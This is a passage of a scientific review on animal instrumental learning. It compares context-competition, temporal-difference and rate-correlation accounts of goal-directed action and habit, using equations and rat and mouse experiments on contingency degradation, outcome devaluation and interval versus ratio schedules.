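The context-competition account comes from a learning rule that Rescorla and Allan Wagner published in 1972. It resembles the model-free rule described earlier, except that the learner compares the reward with the combined prediction of everything present:

ΔV = η(λ − ΣV)

Here V is the strength with which one cue or action predicts the pellet, and ΔV is the change in that strength, whereas the Δ in ΔP means a difference. The learning rate is η, λ is 1 if a pellet arrives and 0 if it doesn't, and ΣV is the sum of the strengths of everything present at that moment. Wagner and Rescorla devised the rule for Pavlovian signals, but it can apply to lever pressing if a press is treated as another predictor. The chamber is then a predictor that is present in every second, including those without a press.

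Before degradation, a press has a 0.05 chance of producing a pellet and the chamber alone produces none, so after long training the press has a strength of 0.05 and the chamber a strength of 0. Free pellets then begin to arrive, also with a probability of 0.05. Suppose η is 0.1, and treat each second as delivering the average of 0.05 pellets. In the first second without a press, the rat expects nothing, so the chamber's strength rises by 0.1 × 0.05, to 0.005. If the rat presses in the next second, it expects 0.05 + 0.005 = 0.055 pellets but gets only 0.05. The error is −0.005, so both strengths fall by 0.0005, the chamber's to 0.0045 and the press's to 0.0495.

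As this continues, the chamber gains strength in seconds without a press, because pellets keep arriving that the rat doesn't fully expect. The press loses strength whenever the rat presses, because the chamber and press together predict too much. Learning settles only when the rat's expectations are correct in both kinds of second. The chamber must then predict 0.05 on its own, and the chamber and press together must also predict 0.05, so the press's strength is zero.

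The same reasoning holds for any pair of probabilities, provided that the rat learns equally fast from reward and non-reward. The chamber acquires a strength of P(O|no A), and the press acquires P(O|A) − P(O|no A), which is ΔP. On the omission schedule, for example, the press ends at −0.05. A rat that follows the rule behaves as if it had calculated the probability difference, although it has only corrected its predictions one second at a time. After enough training, the causal and context-competition accounts predict the same behaviour, so further data from standard degradation sessions cannot separate them.

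The rule needs separate predictions for grain and chocolate to fit the experiments with two foods. If the rat made a single prediction about food in general, free chocolate should reduce the credit given to both levers. With separate predictions, the rat comes to expect chocolate in the chamber, which reduces the credit given only to the chocolate lever. Delamater proposed an extension of this kind after finding the same selectivity in a Pavlovian experiment.

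### Signalling the free food

Turning on a light just before each free pellet can separate the accounts. The light doesn't change ΔP, because the same number of pellets still arrive without a press. If the rat compares the two probabilities, it should press no more than it did without the light. Under the Rescorla-Wagner rule, however, the light comes to predict the free pellets in place of the chamber, so the press keeps its strength and the rat should keep pressing.

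In 1984, Hammond and Weinberg found that signalling the free rewards removed the suppression of lever pressing in rats. Qian and colleagues later found a similar effect in a Pavlovian experiment with mice. Odour A came on 40% of trials, and water followed it 75% of the time. Another odour came on 20% of trials and was never followed by water, and the remaining 40% of trials were blank, so ΔP for odour A was 0.75. For one group, the experimenters then delivered water without any odour on 75% of the previously blank trials. This raised the probability of water without odour A to 0.5 and cut ΔP to 0.25. These mice licked less in anticipation of water when they smelled odour A.

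A second group received the same extra water, but a third odour came before it. ΔP for odour A was again 0.25, yet these mice licked after odour A about as much as mice that had received no extra water (p = 0.77), and more than mice that had received it without the third odour (p = 0.008). The two groups given extra water drank the same amount, so satiety can't explain the difference between them.

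ΔP in its simple form therefore can't be what controls behaviour, but the causal account can survive with a small change, in which the rat holds other possible causes constant when judging whether pressing matters. When the light is off, a second with a press has a 0.05 chance of a pellet and a second without one has no chance, so a rat that made this comparison would keep pressing. Response competition can also explain the effect, because the rat can use the light to time its visits to the tray and is free to press at other times.

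### Temporal-difference learning and the gap between trials

Qian and colleagues argue that temporal-difference (TD) learning explains their results. TD learning extends the Rescorla-Wagner idea from whole trials to individual moments. Each moment has a value, which is the reward the animal expects from then on, with later rewards counting for less. The prediction error at each moment is

δ = r + γV(next moment) − V(this moment)

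where r is any reward received and γ, a number just below 1, discounts the future. When an odour appears, no reward has arrived yet, so the error is roughly the value of the odour minus the value of the gap before it. If the odour is worth 0.75 and the gap nothing, the error is about 0.75. If unannounced water makes the gap worth 0.3, the error shrinks to about 0.45, even though the odour predicts water as well as ever.

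Qian and colleagues recorded dopamine neurons, which many researchers think carry this error signal. Their response to odour A fell when the extra water came without a cue, but fell much less when an odour signalled the water.

The model's predictions depend on how the learner represents the gap between trials. If the gap has no value, the model predicts that extra water makes no difference. If the learner can time the whole gap perfectly, the model wrongly predicts a weaker response to odour A whether or not an odour announces the extra water, because the next reward is equally far away in both cases. Qian and colleagues found a representation that fitted both groups. They also trained artificial neural networks with TD learning, and the networks developed a similar representation without being given it. This makes it less likely that the researchers had merely tailored the model to the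 data.

Garr, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Mesostriatal dopamine is sensitive to changes in specific cue-reward contingencies*, had reached the opposite conclusion. They played rats a tone and white noise. One sound was followed by grain pellets half the time, and the other by sucrose water. One of these rewards then also arrived free between trials. The rats' tendency to visit the food port and their dopamine response both became weaker for the sound that predicted this reward than for the other sound. In standard TD learning, free food raises the value of the time between trials, which should reduce the response to both sounds equally. Garr and colleagues prefer a model that works backwards from each reward and calculates how often a given cue came before it.

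Neither experiment settles the matter. A TD learner that kept separate predictions for pellets and sucrose could produce the selective effect, as the amended Rescorla-Wagner rule can. The backward-looking model has trouble explaining the results with announced water, because half of all rewards followed odour A in both groups that received extra water, yet only one group licked less. But the mice received only one kind of reward, so their results can't show whether the TD model would account for the effects of two.

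All this evidence is Pavlovian. The odours and sounds came regardless of what the animals did, and licking or visiting the port did not earn the reward. The dispute bears on lever pressing only if animals learn about their actions the same way they learn about signals. Perez and Dickinson trace that assumption to a 1979 proposal by Nicholas Mackintosh and Dickinson, but in their own theory, learning about actions depends instead on the correlation between the rates of pressing and reward.

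### Extinguishing the context

Another possible test is to remove the lever after degradation and leave the rat in the chamber for several sessions without food, so that the chamber stops predicting pellets. Under the Rescorla-Wagner rule, this does not restore the strength the press has lost, because the press can regain it only if the rat presses and gets food. Pressing should therefore stay low when the lever returns. But if the rat keeps a running tally of both probabilities, the extra sessions add many seconds with neither a press nor a pellet. P(O|no A) falls, ΔP rises above zero, and pressing should recover. Comparator theories also predict recovery, because they hold that the animal keeps what it learned about a cue or action and responds according to how that compares with what it currently expects from the context.

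Results from pigeons seem to fit the comparator view. In *Resurgence of responding after the cessation of response-independent reinforcement* (Epstein and Skinner, 1980), hungry pigeons pecked rapidly at a moving dot that came before food. They almost stopped when the dot and the food were no longer correlated. When the food then stopped altogether, pecking returned at nearly 200 pecks a minute. If degradation had erased what the birds had learned about the dot, they should not have started again. Delamater cites three later pigeon studies that also found substantial recovery.

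Delamater's rats behaved differently from the pigeons. They visited the food tray less during a signal whose food was also delivered without the signal than during another signal, and this difference persisted through three tests without food (9.6 against 13.3 visits a minute). In the lever-pressing experiments, the difference between the degraded and non-degraded actions also survived a test without food. Such tests also extinguish the context, though perhaps too briefly to remove its influence. Garr and colleagues changed the context in one experiment and concluded that its value was not responsible for their effect. The evidence from rats therefore favours a lasting loss of learning over a comparison made at the time of the test. However, Delamater admits that nobody understands why pigeons differ, and the pigeon results and the rat experiments by Delamater and by Garr and colleagues are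 all Pavlovian.

### Devaluing the outcome after degradation

Devaluation after degradation shows more directly whether an animal still connects its action with the outcome. If free food has only been distracting the rat, the connection should be intact, and devaluing the food should reduce whatever pressing remains. If the press has lost its strength as a predictor, or the rat has concluded that pressing does nothing, devaluing the food should no longer affect pressing. The test can therefore separate response competition from the other two accounts, but not those two from each other.

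For many years the evidence suggested that the association between a response and its outcome survived contingency degradation. Rescorla found that making an outcome random with respect to a response could greatly reduce responding yet leave the association largely intact. The association showed up both in devaluation tests and in transfer tests, which check whether a signal for a particular food encourages the action that used to earn that food.

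In *Response-independent outcome presentations weaken the instrumental response-outcome association*, Crimmins, Burton and colleagues (2022) at first obtained the same result. In two experiments with two levers and two foods, giving one food for free reduced pressing on the lever that earned it, but that pressing remained sensitive to devaluation. They suspected that each lever, which had its own location and was always paired with the same food, had become a Pavlovian signal for that food. A rat that had lost its appetite for chocolate might then avoid the chocolate lever without remembering that pressing it had produced chocolate.

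Their third experiment removed this difference between the levers by using only one, a vertical lever that the rats could push left for one food and right for the other. The lever was now equally associated with both foods, and only the direction of the push distinguished the two actions. Giving one food free again reduced the action that earned it. This time, devaluation reduced the non-degraded action but had no detectable effect on the degraded one.

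Degradation could hide an effect of devaluation, because a rat that already performs an action less has less room to reduce it further. But degradation also reduced the action in the first two experiments, and devaluation still had an effect there. The third experiment is therefore fairly good evidence that free food weakens what a rat knows about its action, and that earlier studies may have missed this because the rats could choose correctly from the levers alone. By the usual devaluation test, the responses that remained after degradation were habits, even though the other action, which the rats learned and performed with the same lever, was still goal-directed.

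## The rate-correlation theory

According to the rate-correlation theory, an animal learns that pressing produces pellets if it gets more pellets at times when it presses more. Pressing more brings a rat more pellets on a ratio schedule but hardly any more on an interval schedule, so a rat on an interval schedule keeps pressing without learning much about what pressing achieves.

### How the theory developed

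The theory began as an account of how fast animals respond. In 1973 the psychologist William Baum proposed a version of Thorndike's law of effect that relied on correlation instead of contiguity. He divided a session into successive periods, counted the responses and rewards in each, and plotted rewards against responses. On a ratio schedule the points slope upwards, because animals earn more rewards in periods when they respond more. On an interval schedule the points are nearly level.

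In 1985 Dickinson proposed that the same correlation, as experienced by the animal, determines how strongly it learns that its response produces the outcome. He combined this with a second system, Thorndike's stimulus-response habit.

Baum's law didn't specify how long the periods should be, and a theorist who chooses the length after seeing the data can fit almost any result. The length matters because rats have learned to press a lever for immediate pellets even when pressing made them lose free pellets later, so that more pressing went with less food over the whole session. Killeen, in *Mathematical Principles of Reinforcement* (1994), placed the correlation in the animal's short-term memory, which can't hold a whole session.

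The current theory also uses a short memory. Dickinson and Pérez (2018), in *Actions and Habits*, described a goal-directed system and a habit system that run in parallel and whose outputs add together. Perez and Dickinson presented the equations in a 2019 preprint, and the final version appeared in Pérez and Dickinson (2020), *A theory of actions and habits*. The two versions have the same basic design, but their summaries explain habits differently. The preprint's summary attributes habits to the probability of contiguous reward, while the published summary attributes them to the total prediction error, which describes the equations better.

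Baum has continued to develop his own approach, which uses neither system. *Explaining Performance on Interval and Ratio Schedules with a Molar View* (2025) treats behaviour as a division of time among competing activities. Each activity's share of time equals its share of the total "competitive weight", which depends on variables such as the rate, amount and immediacy of food. These equations describe how much time an animal spends pressing, whereas Dickinson asked whether the animal knows what pressing earns.

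### Memory and the correlation

In the simulations, the animal's memory holds 20 samples of 20 seconds each, or 400 seconds in all. Each sample records how many times the animal pressed and how many pellets arrived. When a new sample enters memory the oldest one drops out, and the animal calculates the correlation across the samples it now holds:

r = Σ(bᵢ − b̄)(oᵢ − ō) / (m·s_b·s_o)

Here r is the correlation (not the reward, as in the earlier equations), bᵢ and oᵢ are the presses and pellets in sample i, b̄ and ō are their averages, s_b and s_o are their standard deviations, and m is the number of samples.

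Suppose a memory has only four samples, with 10, 20, 10 and 20 presses and 1, 2, 1 and 2 pellets. The averages are 15 presses and 1.5 pellets. In each sample, both counts are above average or both are below, by 5 presses and 0.5 pellets, so the product of the two deviations is 2.5 and the four products sum to 10. The standard deviations are 5 and 0.5, so the denominator is 4 × 5 × 0.5 = 10 and the correlation is 10/10 = 1.

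Now suppose the pellet counts are 1, 2, 2 and 1. Two of the products are 2.5 and two are −2.5, so the correlation is 0. The rat has still pressed 60 times and earned 6 pellets, or one pellet per ten presses. A learner that stored only the average reward per press would store 0.1 in both cases.

The latest correlation would be an erratic guide on its own, so the model combines it with past values to give the goal-directed strength, g:

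g = θr + (1 − θ)r̄

where r̄ is the running average of the correlations so far and θ is a weight between 0 and 1. After the kth correlation, the running average moves by 1/k of the gap between itself and the new value. With θ at 0.5, a rat whose correlation has averaged 0.2 and is now 0.4 has a g of 0.3. The preprint starts this updating after the third cycle and the accepted version after the first, which can hardly matter in simulations of up to 2,000 cycles.

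If the memory contains no pellets or no presses, the correlation is undefined because the formula would divide by zero. The animal then keeps its previous value of g. This rule produces the theory's prediction about extinction.

Perez and Dickinson chose 20-second samples mainly to limit the total memory to a few minutes. They tried samples of 10 to 120 seconds and found that the length made little difference to the correlation. They also found that other values of θ gave the same results.

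### Why ratio schedules give a higher correlation

For a ratio schedule, one can work out the correlation without a simulation. Suppose the rat presses with the same chance p in every second, and each press pays with chance n. In a sample of T seconds, the number of presses has a variance of Tp(1 − p) and the number of pellets has a variance of Tnp(1 − np). The covariance is n times the variance of the presses, since each extra press brings n extra pellets on average. Dividing the covariance by the two standard deviations gives

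r = √[n(1 − p)/(1 − np)]

T has cancelled out, which explains why the length of the samples mattered so little.

When a rat presses 30 times a minute on an RI 60 s schedule, about one press in 31 produces a pellet. A yoked rat pressing at the same speed on the matching ratio schedule would have a rate correlation of about 0.13. On the interval schedule the correlation would be close to zero, because the number of pellets in a sample depends almost entirely on how many the schedule made available.

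A correlation of 0.13 would be hard for a rat to detect. With only 20 samples in memory, the measured correlation would typically differ by chance from its true value by about 0.2, so the rat couldn't reliably tell the two schedules apart from a single memory's worth of experience. It would need the running average and many minutes of training. The difference is easier to detect on richer schedules. Perez and Dickinson simulated the 1983 experiment with an RI 15 s schedule and a ratio schedule with the same probability of reward, in sessions of 30 pellets. By the third session, g averaged about 0.4 on the ratio schedule and nearly zero on the interval schedule.

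The correlation also depends on how often presses are rewarded. At 30 presses a minute, it is about 0.23 on RR 10 and 0.13 on RR 30, so animals should press faster on the smaller ratio. Mazur found this pattern in hungry rats in 1983, after excluding the time they spent collecting and eating each pellet. In simulations of interval schedules from 30 to 90 seconds, the model also responded more slowly as the interval grew. Bradshaw and colleagues had found the same pattern in rats working for milk in 1981. The theory can therefore explain basic facts about response rate, but these results don't favour it over its rivals, because theories based on reward probability also predict Mazur's result.

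Contingency degradation reduces pressing in the model because samples with many presses then contain no more pellets than samples with few or none, so the correlation disappears. To explain why free chocolate reduces pressing for grain less than free grain does, the model has to keep separate counts and a separate g for each food, an addition the Rescorla-Wagner rule also needed.

### Why steady pressing should become habitual

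A correlation needs variation, so a rat that presses about equally often in every sample can't find out what happens when it presses more, even on a ratio schedule. On RR 20, the formula gives a correlation of 0.21 at 6 presses a minute, 0.16 at 30 and 0.07 at 54. A rat that pressed exactly once in every second would have no variation to learn from.

In simulated ratio training, g accordingly rises at first and then declines as the animal speeds up, while habit strength grows. The theory thus predicts that ratio-trained animals also become less sensitive to devaluation with long training, but later than interval-trained ones. An animal should stay goal-directed indefinitely if its rate of pressing keeps varying and its rewards vary with it, since neither the schedule nor the number of rewards is decisive in itself.

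This prediction depends on a simplifying limit of one press a second, which means that simulated animals that press fast must also press regularly. Without that limit, if presses occurred at random moments, the number per sample would vary more as the rat sped up, and the correlation would be √n at any speed, or 0.22 on RR 20. A real rat should therefore lose goal-directed control only if its pressing becomes more regular than chance. Rats often press in bursts, so whether their pressing becomes that regular needs to be measured. Several experiments have found goal-directed control even after extended training.

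### The habit system

A rate-correlation system can't explain all lever pressing on its own. Animals press steadily on interval schedules for weeks, although g should be close to zero. The system also doesn't explain why animals stop pressing when the pellets stop, because g then stays where it was. Perez and Dickinson therefore add a habit strength, h, which changes after every press.

After a rewarded press: h ← h + α₊[1 − (h + g)]

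After an unrewarded press: h ← h − α₋(h + g)

The learning rates α₊ and α₋ lie between 0 and 1. The prediction error compares what happened with h + g, the combined strength of both systems, on the reasoning that a pellet is surprising only if neither system predicted it. The Rescorla-Wagner rule sums predictions for the same reason. The habit system doesn't record which reward came, so devaluation doesn't change h directly.

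Most presses on these schedules go unrewarded, so α₊ has to be larger than α₋ or the habit would wither. Habit strength stops changing, on average, when the gains from rewarded presses balance the losses from unrewarded ones:

h + g = nα₊ / [nα₊ + (1 − n)α₋]

On RR 20, the total would settle at 0.05 if the learning rates were equal and at about 0.34 if α₊ were ten times α₋.

The two strengths then determine the chance p that the animal presses in a given second:

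p = 1 / (1 + e^(−τ(Ig + h − C)))

I is the current worth of the outcome. It is 1 if the animal wants the outcome and 0 after complete devaluation, which therefore removes g from the sum and leaves h unchanged. C is the total strength at which the chance of a press is one half, and τ sets how steeply the chance rises around that point.

This example uses a τ of 5 and a C of 0.5, chosen only for illustration. A ratio-trained rat with a g of 0.4 and an h of 0.3 would press about 44 times a minute. Devaluation would cut this to about 16. An interval-trained rat with the same h and a g of 0 would press about 16 times a minute both before and after devaluation.

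### Why the two systems add

The example follows the 1983 results, in which devaluation reduced the ratio-trained rats' pressing only to about the rate of the interval-trained rats with the same probability of reward. Perez and Dickinson reason that equal probabilities should have produced equal habits. If devaluation removed the goal-directed part of the ratio-trained rats' pressing, only the habit remained, and it matched the habit of the interval-trained rats. The ratio-trained rats' faster pressing before devaluation would then be the habit plus the goal-directed contribution.

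The alternative is that only one system controls lever pressing at a time. If so, a goal-directed rat should have almost no reason to press for food that makes it ill, and the ratio-trained rats should have pressed much less than the interval-trained ones. Some ratio-trained rats might have been goal-directed and others habitual, giving an intermediate average, but that average would have matched the interval group's only by coincidence.

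The evidence for addition is still slight. It rests on a failure to find a difference between groups, and an incomplete aversion could also explain the residual pressing. The habit equations also predict that the groups should eventually differ. Because the prediction error includes g, a strong goal-directed system makes each pellet less surprising and slows the growth of the habit. In the long run h + g settles at the same total on both schedules, so the ratio-trained rats should have the weaker habit and press less after devaluation than the interval-trained rats. The difference may have been too small to detect after only 60 rewards on the schedule. Comparing the residual pressing after longer training would test this part of the model, provided the ratio-trained rats were still goal-directed.

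### Extinction

When the experimenter stops delivering pellets, the last one leaves the rat's memory within 400 seconds. From then on the rat can't compute a correlation, so g stays fixed, and pressing declines only because each unrewarded press lowers h. The size of each decrease depends on h + g, so h falls past zero until it reaches −g and the two cancel. A rat that has stopped pressing should therefore still know what pressing used to earn, with a negative habit suppressing the response.

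Rescorla had reached a very similar conclusion from experiments. In *Inhibitory associations between S and R in extinction*, Rescorla (1993) trained 16 rats to make four responses, each during its own signal. Two sounds signalled lever pressing and chain pulling, and two lights signalled nose poking and handle pulling. One response of each pair earned pellets and the other earned sucrose. Lever pressing then stopped earning a reward during its sound for half the rats, and chain pulling did for the other half. After six days, the rats made the unrewarded response about once every two minutes.

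Rescorla then brought lever pressing and chain pulling back to a similar level by letting the rats earn a third reward, a solution of the carbohydrate Polycose. In an unrewarded test, the lights came on while the lever or chain was available. The light that had signalled pellets increased the response that used to earn pellets more than the one that used to earn sucrose, and the reverse held for the sucrose light. This effect was about as large for the extinguished response as for the other, so extinction seemed to have left the response-outcome association intact. But the sound that had originally accompanied the extinguished response no longer increased it more than the other sound did. Three further experiments in the paper indicated that the rats had learned not to make a particular response in the presence of a particular signal. This is close to what a negative h means in the model,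 which came much later.

In Rescorla's other work too, devaluing the original outcome after extinction and some retraining still reduced the response that had earned it. In the model, retraining with a different reward rebuilds the habit without changing the old g, because the memory contains none of the original outcome. Devaluation lasts several days, during which a weakened association might recover by itself. Rescorla (1996) addressed this concern in *Response-outcome associations remain functional through interference treatments* and concluded that the associations had stayed functional throughout.

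However, the theory contradicts Rescorla's view that the association also survives when the outcome becomes random. Random pellets keep the memory full, so the rat can still compute the correlation, which is now near zero, and it loses g. The experiment by Crimmins and colleagues with a two-way lever supports the theory on this point.

That experiment also casts some doubt on the extinction results. Rescorla's rats had a separate device for each food, so a light that reminded a rat of pellets might have drawn it to the lever even if it had forgotten what pressing earned. Repeating the extinction experiment with a single two-way lever would show whether knowledge of the action survives extinction.

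### Two anomalies

Pérez and Dickinson acknowledge two sets of findings that the theory doesn't explain. The first is that ratio-trained animals keep pressing faster than interval-trained ones after long training. In the model, the difference should fade. As pressing becomes steadier, g shrinks on the ratio schedule too. If the probabilities of reward are equal, the habit equations bring h + g to the same total on both schedules, which makes the rates of pressing equal.

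Rewarded pauses could explain the missing difference. The simulated animals press at random and learn nothing about pauses, whereas real animals on an interval schedule may learn to wait. Results from Pérez, Aitken and colleagues seemed to support this, since their rats pressed about as fast on the regulated-probability schedule, which removes the reward for waiting, as on a ratio schedule.

But the regulated schedule is a weaker test of rate correlation than its feedback function suggests, because its chance of reward changes only slowly. If a rat speeds up for 20 seconds, it earns more pellets in those 20 seconds but has a lower chance of reward afterwards. In a memory of 20-second samples, the regulated schedule would therefore look much like a ratio schedule. The similar speeds of pressing fit the rate-correlation model as well as they fit the explanation by pauses, though under either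 interpretation the model still fails after long training.

The other anomaly is control by stimuli. Animals readily learn to respond when one signal is present and not when another is, but the equations don't represent which signal is present. Gremel and Costa tested mice in two settings, and the model could reproduce their results only if each mouse kept a separate record for each setting.

A single record would also produce false correlations. Suppose an interval schedule delivers pellets only while a light is on, and the rat has learned to press only then. Samples with the light on contain many presses and some pellets, and samples with it off contain neither. The correlation across all the samples would be high, although pressing faster while the light is on would earn almost nothing extra. The theory would then predict strong goal-directed control, even though the rat has no more control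 over its rate of reward than before.

Hammond and Weinberg's result with signalled free rewards is as much a problem for the rate-correlation theory as for the simple probability difference. Signalled free rewards lower the correlation as much as unsignalled ones, yet the signal protected the rats' pressing. The theory could be amended so that the rat doesn't count signalled rewards, but it would then have to explain how the rat decides which rewards to leave out.

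### Reward probability in reinforcement learning

In standard reinforcement learning, an action's value depends on the probability that it is rewarded. If that probability is the same on a ratio and an interval schedule, model-free and model-based learners will both give pressing the same value on the two schedules, and neither should be more sensitive to devaluation after ratio training.

In a series of papers from 2005 to 2007, Yael Niv and co-workers extended reinforcement learning to explain how fast animals respond. Their learner weighs the extra reward from responding faster against the extra effort, and speeds up until going any faster would take more effort than the reward is worth. It settles at a lower rate on an interval schedule, where extra responses bring little extra reward. This explains why interval-trained animals respond more slowly, without predicting that the difference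 between schedules fades, a prediction that is a problem for the rate-correlation model. But as Perez and Dickinson point out, the learner is model-free, so it should be insensitive to devaluation on both schedules.

A model-based learner could work out that pressing quickly is worthwhile only on the ratio schedule, but it would stop pressing on either schedule once the pellets were devalued. It therefore wouldn't explain why the schedule affects which kind of control the animal uses. A 2019 model by Miller and co-workers can produce different sensitivities to devaluation, though Perez and Dickinson object that it does so only by adding arbitrary assumptions.

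In the rate-correlation theory, the correlation measures how much evidence the animal has that its behaviour affects how often reward comes. The value of the reward enters separately, as I. Presses can often produce reward yet give the animal little such evidence, as happened with the interval-trained rats in the rate-matched half of the 1983 experiment.

Reward probability and rate correlation usually rise and fall together, so a fair test has to change one while holding the other constant. *Instrumental behavior in humans is sensitive to the correlation between response rate* (2020) compared people's performance on two kinds of interval schedule with equivalent correlations but different probabilities of reward. As the theory predicts, performance didn't differ between them. However, this test concerned only performance, and the case for the theory as an account of habit still depends mainly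 on devaluation experiments with rats and mice.

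## Timing, reward density and amount of training as rival causes

It would count against the rate-correlation theory if two schedules gave the same return for extra pressing but only one produced habits. Fixed interval (FI) and random interval (RI) schedules come close to allowing this comparison. On FI 60 s, a pellet becomes available exactly every minute instead of at random times, but an animal that presses steadily gains about as little from pressing faster as it does on RI 60 s.

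### Fixed and random intervals in mice

DeRusso, Fan and colleagues (2010), in *Instrumental uncertainty as a determinant of behavior under interval schedules of reinforcement*, trained three groups of mice on schedules with the same average interval, 60 seconds, but different predictability. At the end of each cycle of T seconds, a pellet became available with probability p, so the average wait was T/p. The first group had 60-second cycles and a probability of 1, which makes a fixed interval. The second had 30-second cycles and a probability of 0.5, and the third had 6-second cycles and a probability of 0.1. The standard deviations of the wait were 0, 42 and 57 seconds, respectively.

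After two sessions on these schedules, each mouse had two five-minute tests without pellets, one after an hour of eating the pellets it had been earning and one after an hour of eating ordinary chow. All three groups pressed less after eating the pellets. Four training sessions later, the fixed-interval mice still pressed less, but the random-interval mice no longer did. The groups had pressed at similar rates during acquisition, so pressing rate is unlikely to explain this difference.

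The mice then moved to an omission schedule with a 20-second wait. By the second day, the fixed-interval mice had reduced their pressing more than the mice on the most random schedule. This result is harder to interpret because a mouse had to wait 20 seconds to discover that waiting was rewarded. The fixed-interval mice had already learned to pause after each pellet, so they may have discovered this sooner. The devaluation result is better evidence, although the researchers, like Wiltgen and colleagues, reported no direct test of the difference between groups.

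A defender of the rate-correlation theory can reply that mice on a fixed interval don't press steadily. They pause after a pellet and press faster as the minute runs out, so the busiest stretches tend to end in food. Suppose a mouse presses 2 times in the first 20 seconds after a pellet, 8 times in the next 20 and 20 times in the last 20. If the 20-second samples in its memory end just as each pellet arrives, the correlation between presses and pellets is 0.94. If each pellet instead arrives at the very start of a sample, that sample also contains the pause after the pellet, and the correlation is −0.76. Over all possible alignments, the correlation is about 0.13. This is small, but it matches the correlation on a ratio schedule that rewards one press in 31 at the same overall speed, whereas steady pressing on a random interval produces almost no correlation.

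DeRusso and colleagues measured the local correlation between presses and pellets and found no difference between the groups. But they divided each minute into 300 bins of a fifth of a second, and correlated the average number of presses with the average number of pellets across the bins. At that scale, the measure mainly reflects how soon a pellet follows the press that earns it, and delivery was immediate on every schedule. The theory concerns whether longer stretches with more pressing also contain more pellets. The experiment therefore rules out a simple explanation based on the overall feedback function, but leaves the theory's own version of correlation largely untested.

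### The average wait from press to pellet

DeRusso and colleagues favour contiguity as the explanation. They found that the time from each press to the next pellet was much shorter on the fixed interval. They compare a mouse on a random interval to someone waiting for emails from a person who writes at unpredictable times. Checking constantly means reading each email soon after it arrives, but most checks come long before the next email.

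The schedule itself produces much of this difference. If a mouse pressed evenly throughout a fixed minute, its presses would come 30 seconds before the next pellet on average. On an ideal random interval schedule, the average would be about 60 seconds, because the expected remaining wait is still a minute however long the mouse has already waited. A mouse that learns to press late in the fixed interval shortens the average time from press to pellet further.

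However, the average wait from a press to the next pellet may explain why fixed and random interval schedules differ without explaining why ratio and interval schedules do. On a random ratio schedule, every press has the same chance of producing food. On a random interval schedule, each press collects any food that is available, so the chance of food at the next press depends only on the time since the last one. On both schedules, if the animal's pauses between presses follow no particular order, the average time from any press to the next pellet equals the average time between pellets. In the half of the 1983 experiment that matched rates of reward, ratio and interval rats should therefore have had about the same average wait, yet only the ratio rats were sensitive to devaluation. In the other half, the ratio rats probably pressed faster and so received their pellets sooner, so a difference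 in average wait could explain the result there.

DeRusso and colleagues acknowledge that they manipulated uncertainty and that contiguity changed as a result. Imposing a delay directly would be a more obvious test, but it would probably also change how fast the mice press.

### Correlation against reward density

In *Goal-directed control on interval schedules does not depend on the action-outcome correlation*, Garr, Bushra and colleagues (2019) tested the theory more directly by varying the correlation between rates of pressing and reward among rats that were all on random interval schedules. In their first experiment, the correlation was strong for some rats and weak for others, and both groups were sensitive to devaluation. In the second, they made the same comparison on schedules that delivered food less often, and neither group was sensitive.

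These results are a serious problem for the theory, which predicts a difference between strong and weak correlation in both experiments. But all groups were goal-directed in one experiment and apparently habitual in the other, so a modest effect of correlation could have gone unnoticed. Such an effect would be easier to detect on a schedule of intermediate density, where some rats pass the test and others fail.

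The third experiment confirmed that reward density matters and found that extensive training on these schedules produced goal-directed action, the reverse of the usual pattern. In the fourth, goal-directed control was stronger and appeared sooner on fixed-interval than on random-interval schedules, as DeRusso and colleagues would expect. But rats on random-interval schedules also acquired it after extensive training.

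Animals can fail a devaluation test at different stages of learning. DeRusso's mice adjusted to devaluation early in training and later stopped, which looks like a habit taking over. Some of Garr's rats failed early and passed later, which suggests that they were slow to learn what pressing earned. The interval-trained rats in the 1983 experiment may also have still been learning this, since they had earned only 60 rewards on their schedule. Calling both kinds of failure "habit" hides a difference that matters for theory, because the first requires explaining why knowledge stopped controlling the action, and the second why the animal hadn't yet acquired that knowledge.

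The average wait from a press to the next pellet could explain the effects of both reward density and fixed intervals. Doubling the pellet rate on a random interval schedule halves this wait. With steady pressing, the wait is about the same on FI 60 s as on RI 30 s, so if this wait is what matters, rats on these two schedules should be similarly sensitive to devaluation. Garr and colleagues also discuss uncertainty about when food will come and the probability that a press produces a pellet, which is higher on a denser schedule if the rat presses at the same rate.

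On interval schedules, reward density also affects the correlation between response rate and reward rate. If a rat that presses 10 times a minute doubles its speed, its reward rate rises by about 17% on RI 15 s but by only 5% on RI 60 s. A denser interval schedule is therefore a little more like a ratio schedule. This could help the rate-correlation theory explain the effect of density, but not the comparisons between strong and weak correlation.

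Researchers disagree about the direction of the density effect. *Effect of the reinforcement rate on goal-directed and habitual choices* (2025) found that rats were insensitive to devaluation on the richer of two interval schedules and sensitive to it on the leaner one. Unless the experimenter equalises the number of pellets, a richer schedule also gives rats more exposure to the outcome and more rewarded practice in the same time. Shorter waits might then favour goal-directed control while the extra practice favours habit, and the result would depend on which effect was stronger.

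Garr, Andrew Delamater and co-workers studied the question using ratio schedules in *Maintained goal-directed control with overtraining on ratio schedules* (2021). They proposed that goal-directed control grows with training, and that the average wait affects how much it grows. Rats on fixed and random ratio schedules had different average waits early in training, but the two groups were equally sensitive to devaluation, and their sensitivity seemed to increase over time. In another experiment, each press earned a reward, and the rats remained goal-directed after extended training whether the experimenters devalued the food by satiety or by illness. The equal sensitivity of the fixed and random ratio groups counts against average wait as a general explanation, at least for waits as short as those on ratio schedules.

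### When food becomes predictable

Mark Bouton, Eric Thrailkill and co-workers started from the observation that everyday habits usually have a trigger. Bouton describes experiments with rats in which pressing produced pellets on an RI 30 s schedule during a 30-second tone and never outside it. The rats learned to press 30 to 40 times a minute with the tone on and rarely with it off. An aversion to the pellets still reduced pressing after 4, 22 or even 66 sessions, which suggests that repeating a response to a signal is not enough to make it a habit.

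Rats developed habits when Thrailkill and Bouton's group lengthened the tone from 30 seconds to eight minutes. Many of the 30-second tones ended without a pellet, so the tone did not reliably predict food. An eight-minute tone allows about 16 pellets, and the chance that none becomes available is less than one in a million. The researchers then returned to the 30-second tone and gave one group a pellet in every tone and another a pellet in only half of them, with the same overall rate of reward. The first group developed a habit, while the second remained goal-directed.

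Their explanation borrows from a theory of attention that John Pearce and Geoffrey Hall proposed in 1980 for Pavlovian signals. In its simplest form, attention to a signal depends on how wrong the animal's last prediction was:

α = |λ − ΣV|

Here α is attention, and λ − ΣV is the prediction error from the Rescorla-Wagner rule, with its sign ignored. If a pellet comes during half the tones, the rat's expectation settles around 0.5, so it is wrong by about 0.5 every time and attention stays high. If a pellet comes during every tone, the expectation approaches 1 and attention falls towards zero. Thrailkill and Bouton suggest that animals similarly stop attending to their own response once its reward is no longer surprising, and that the response then becomes a habit.

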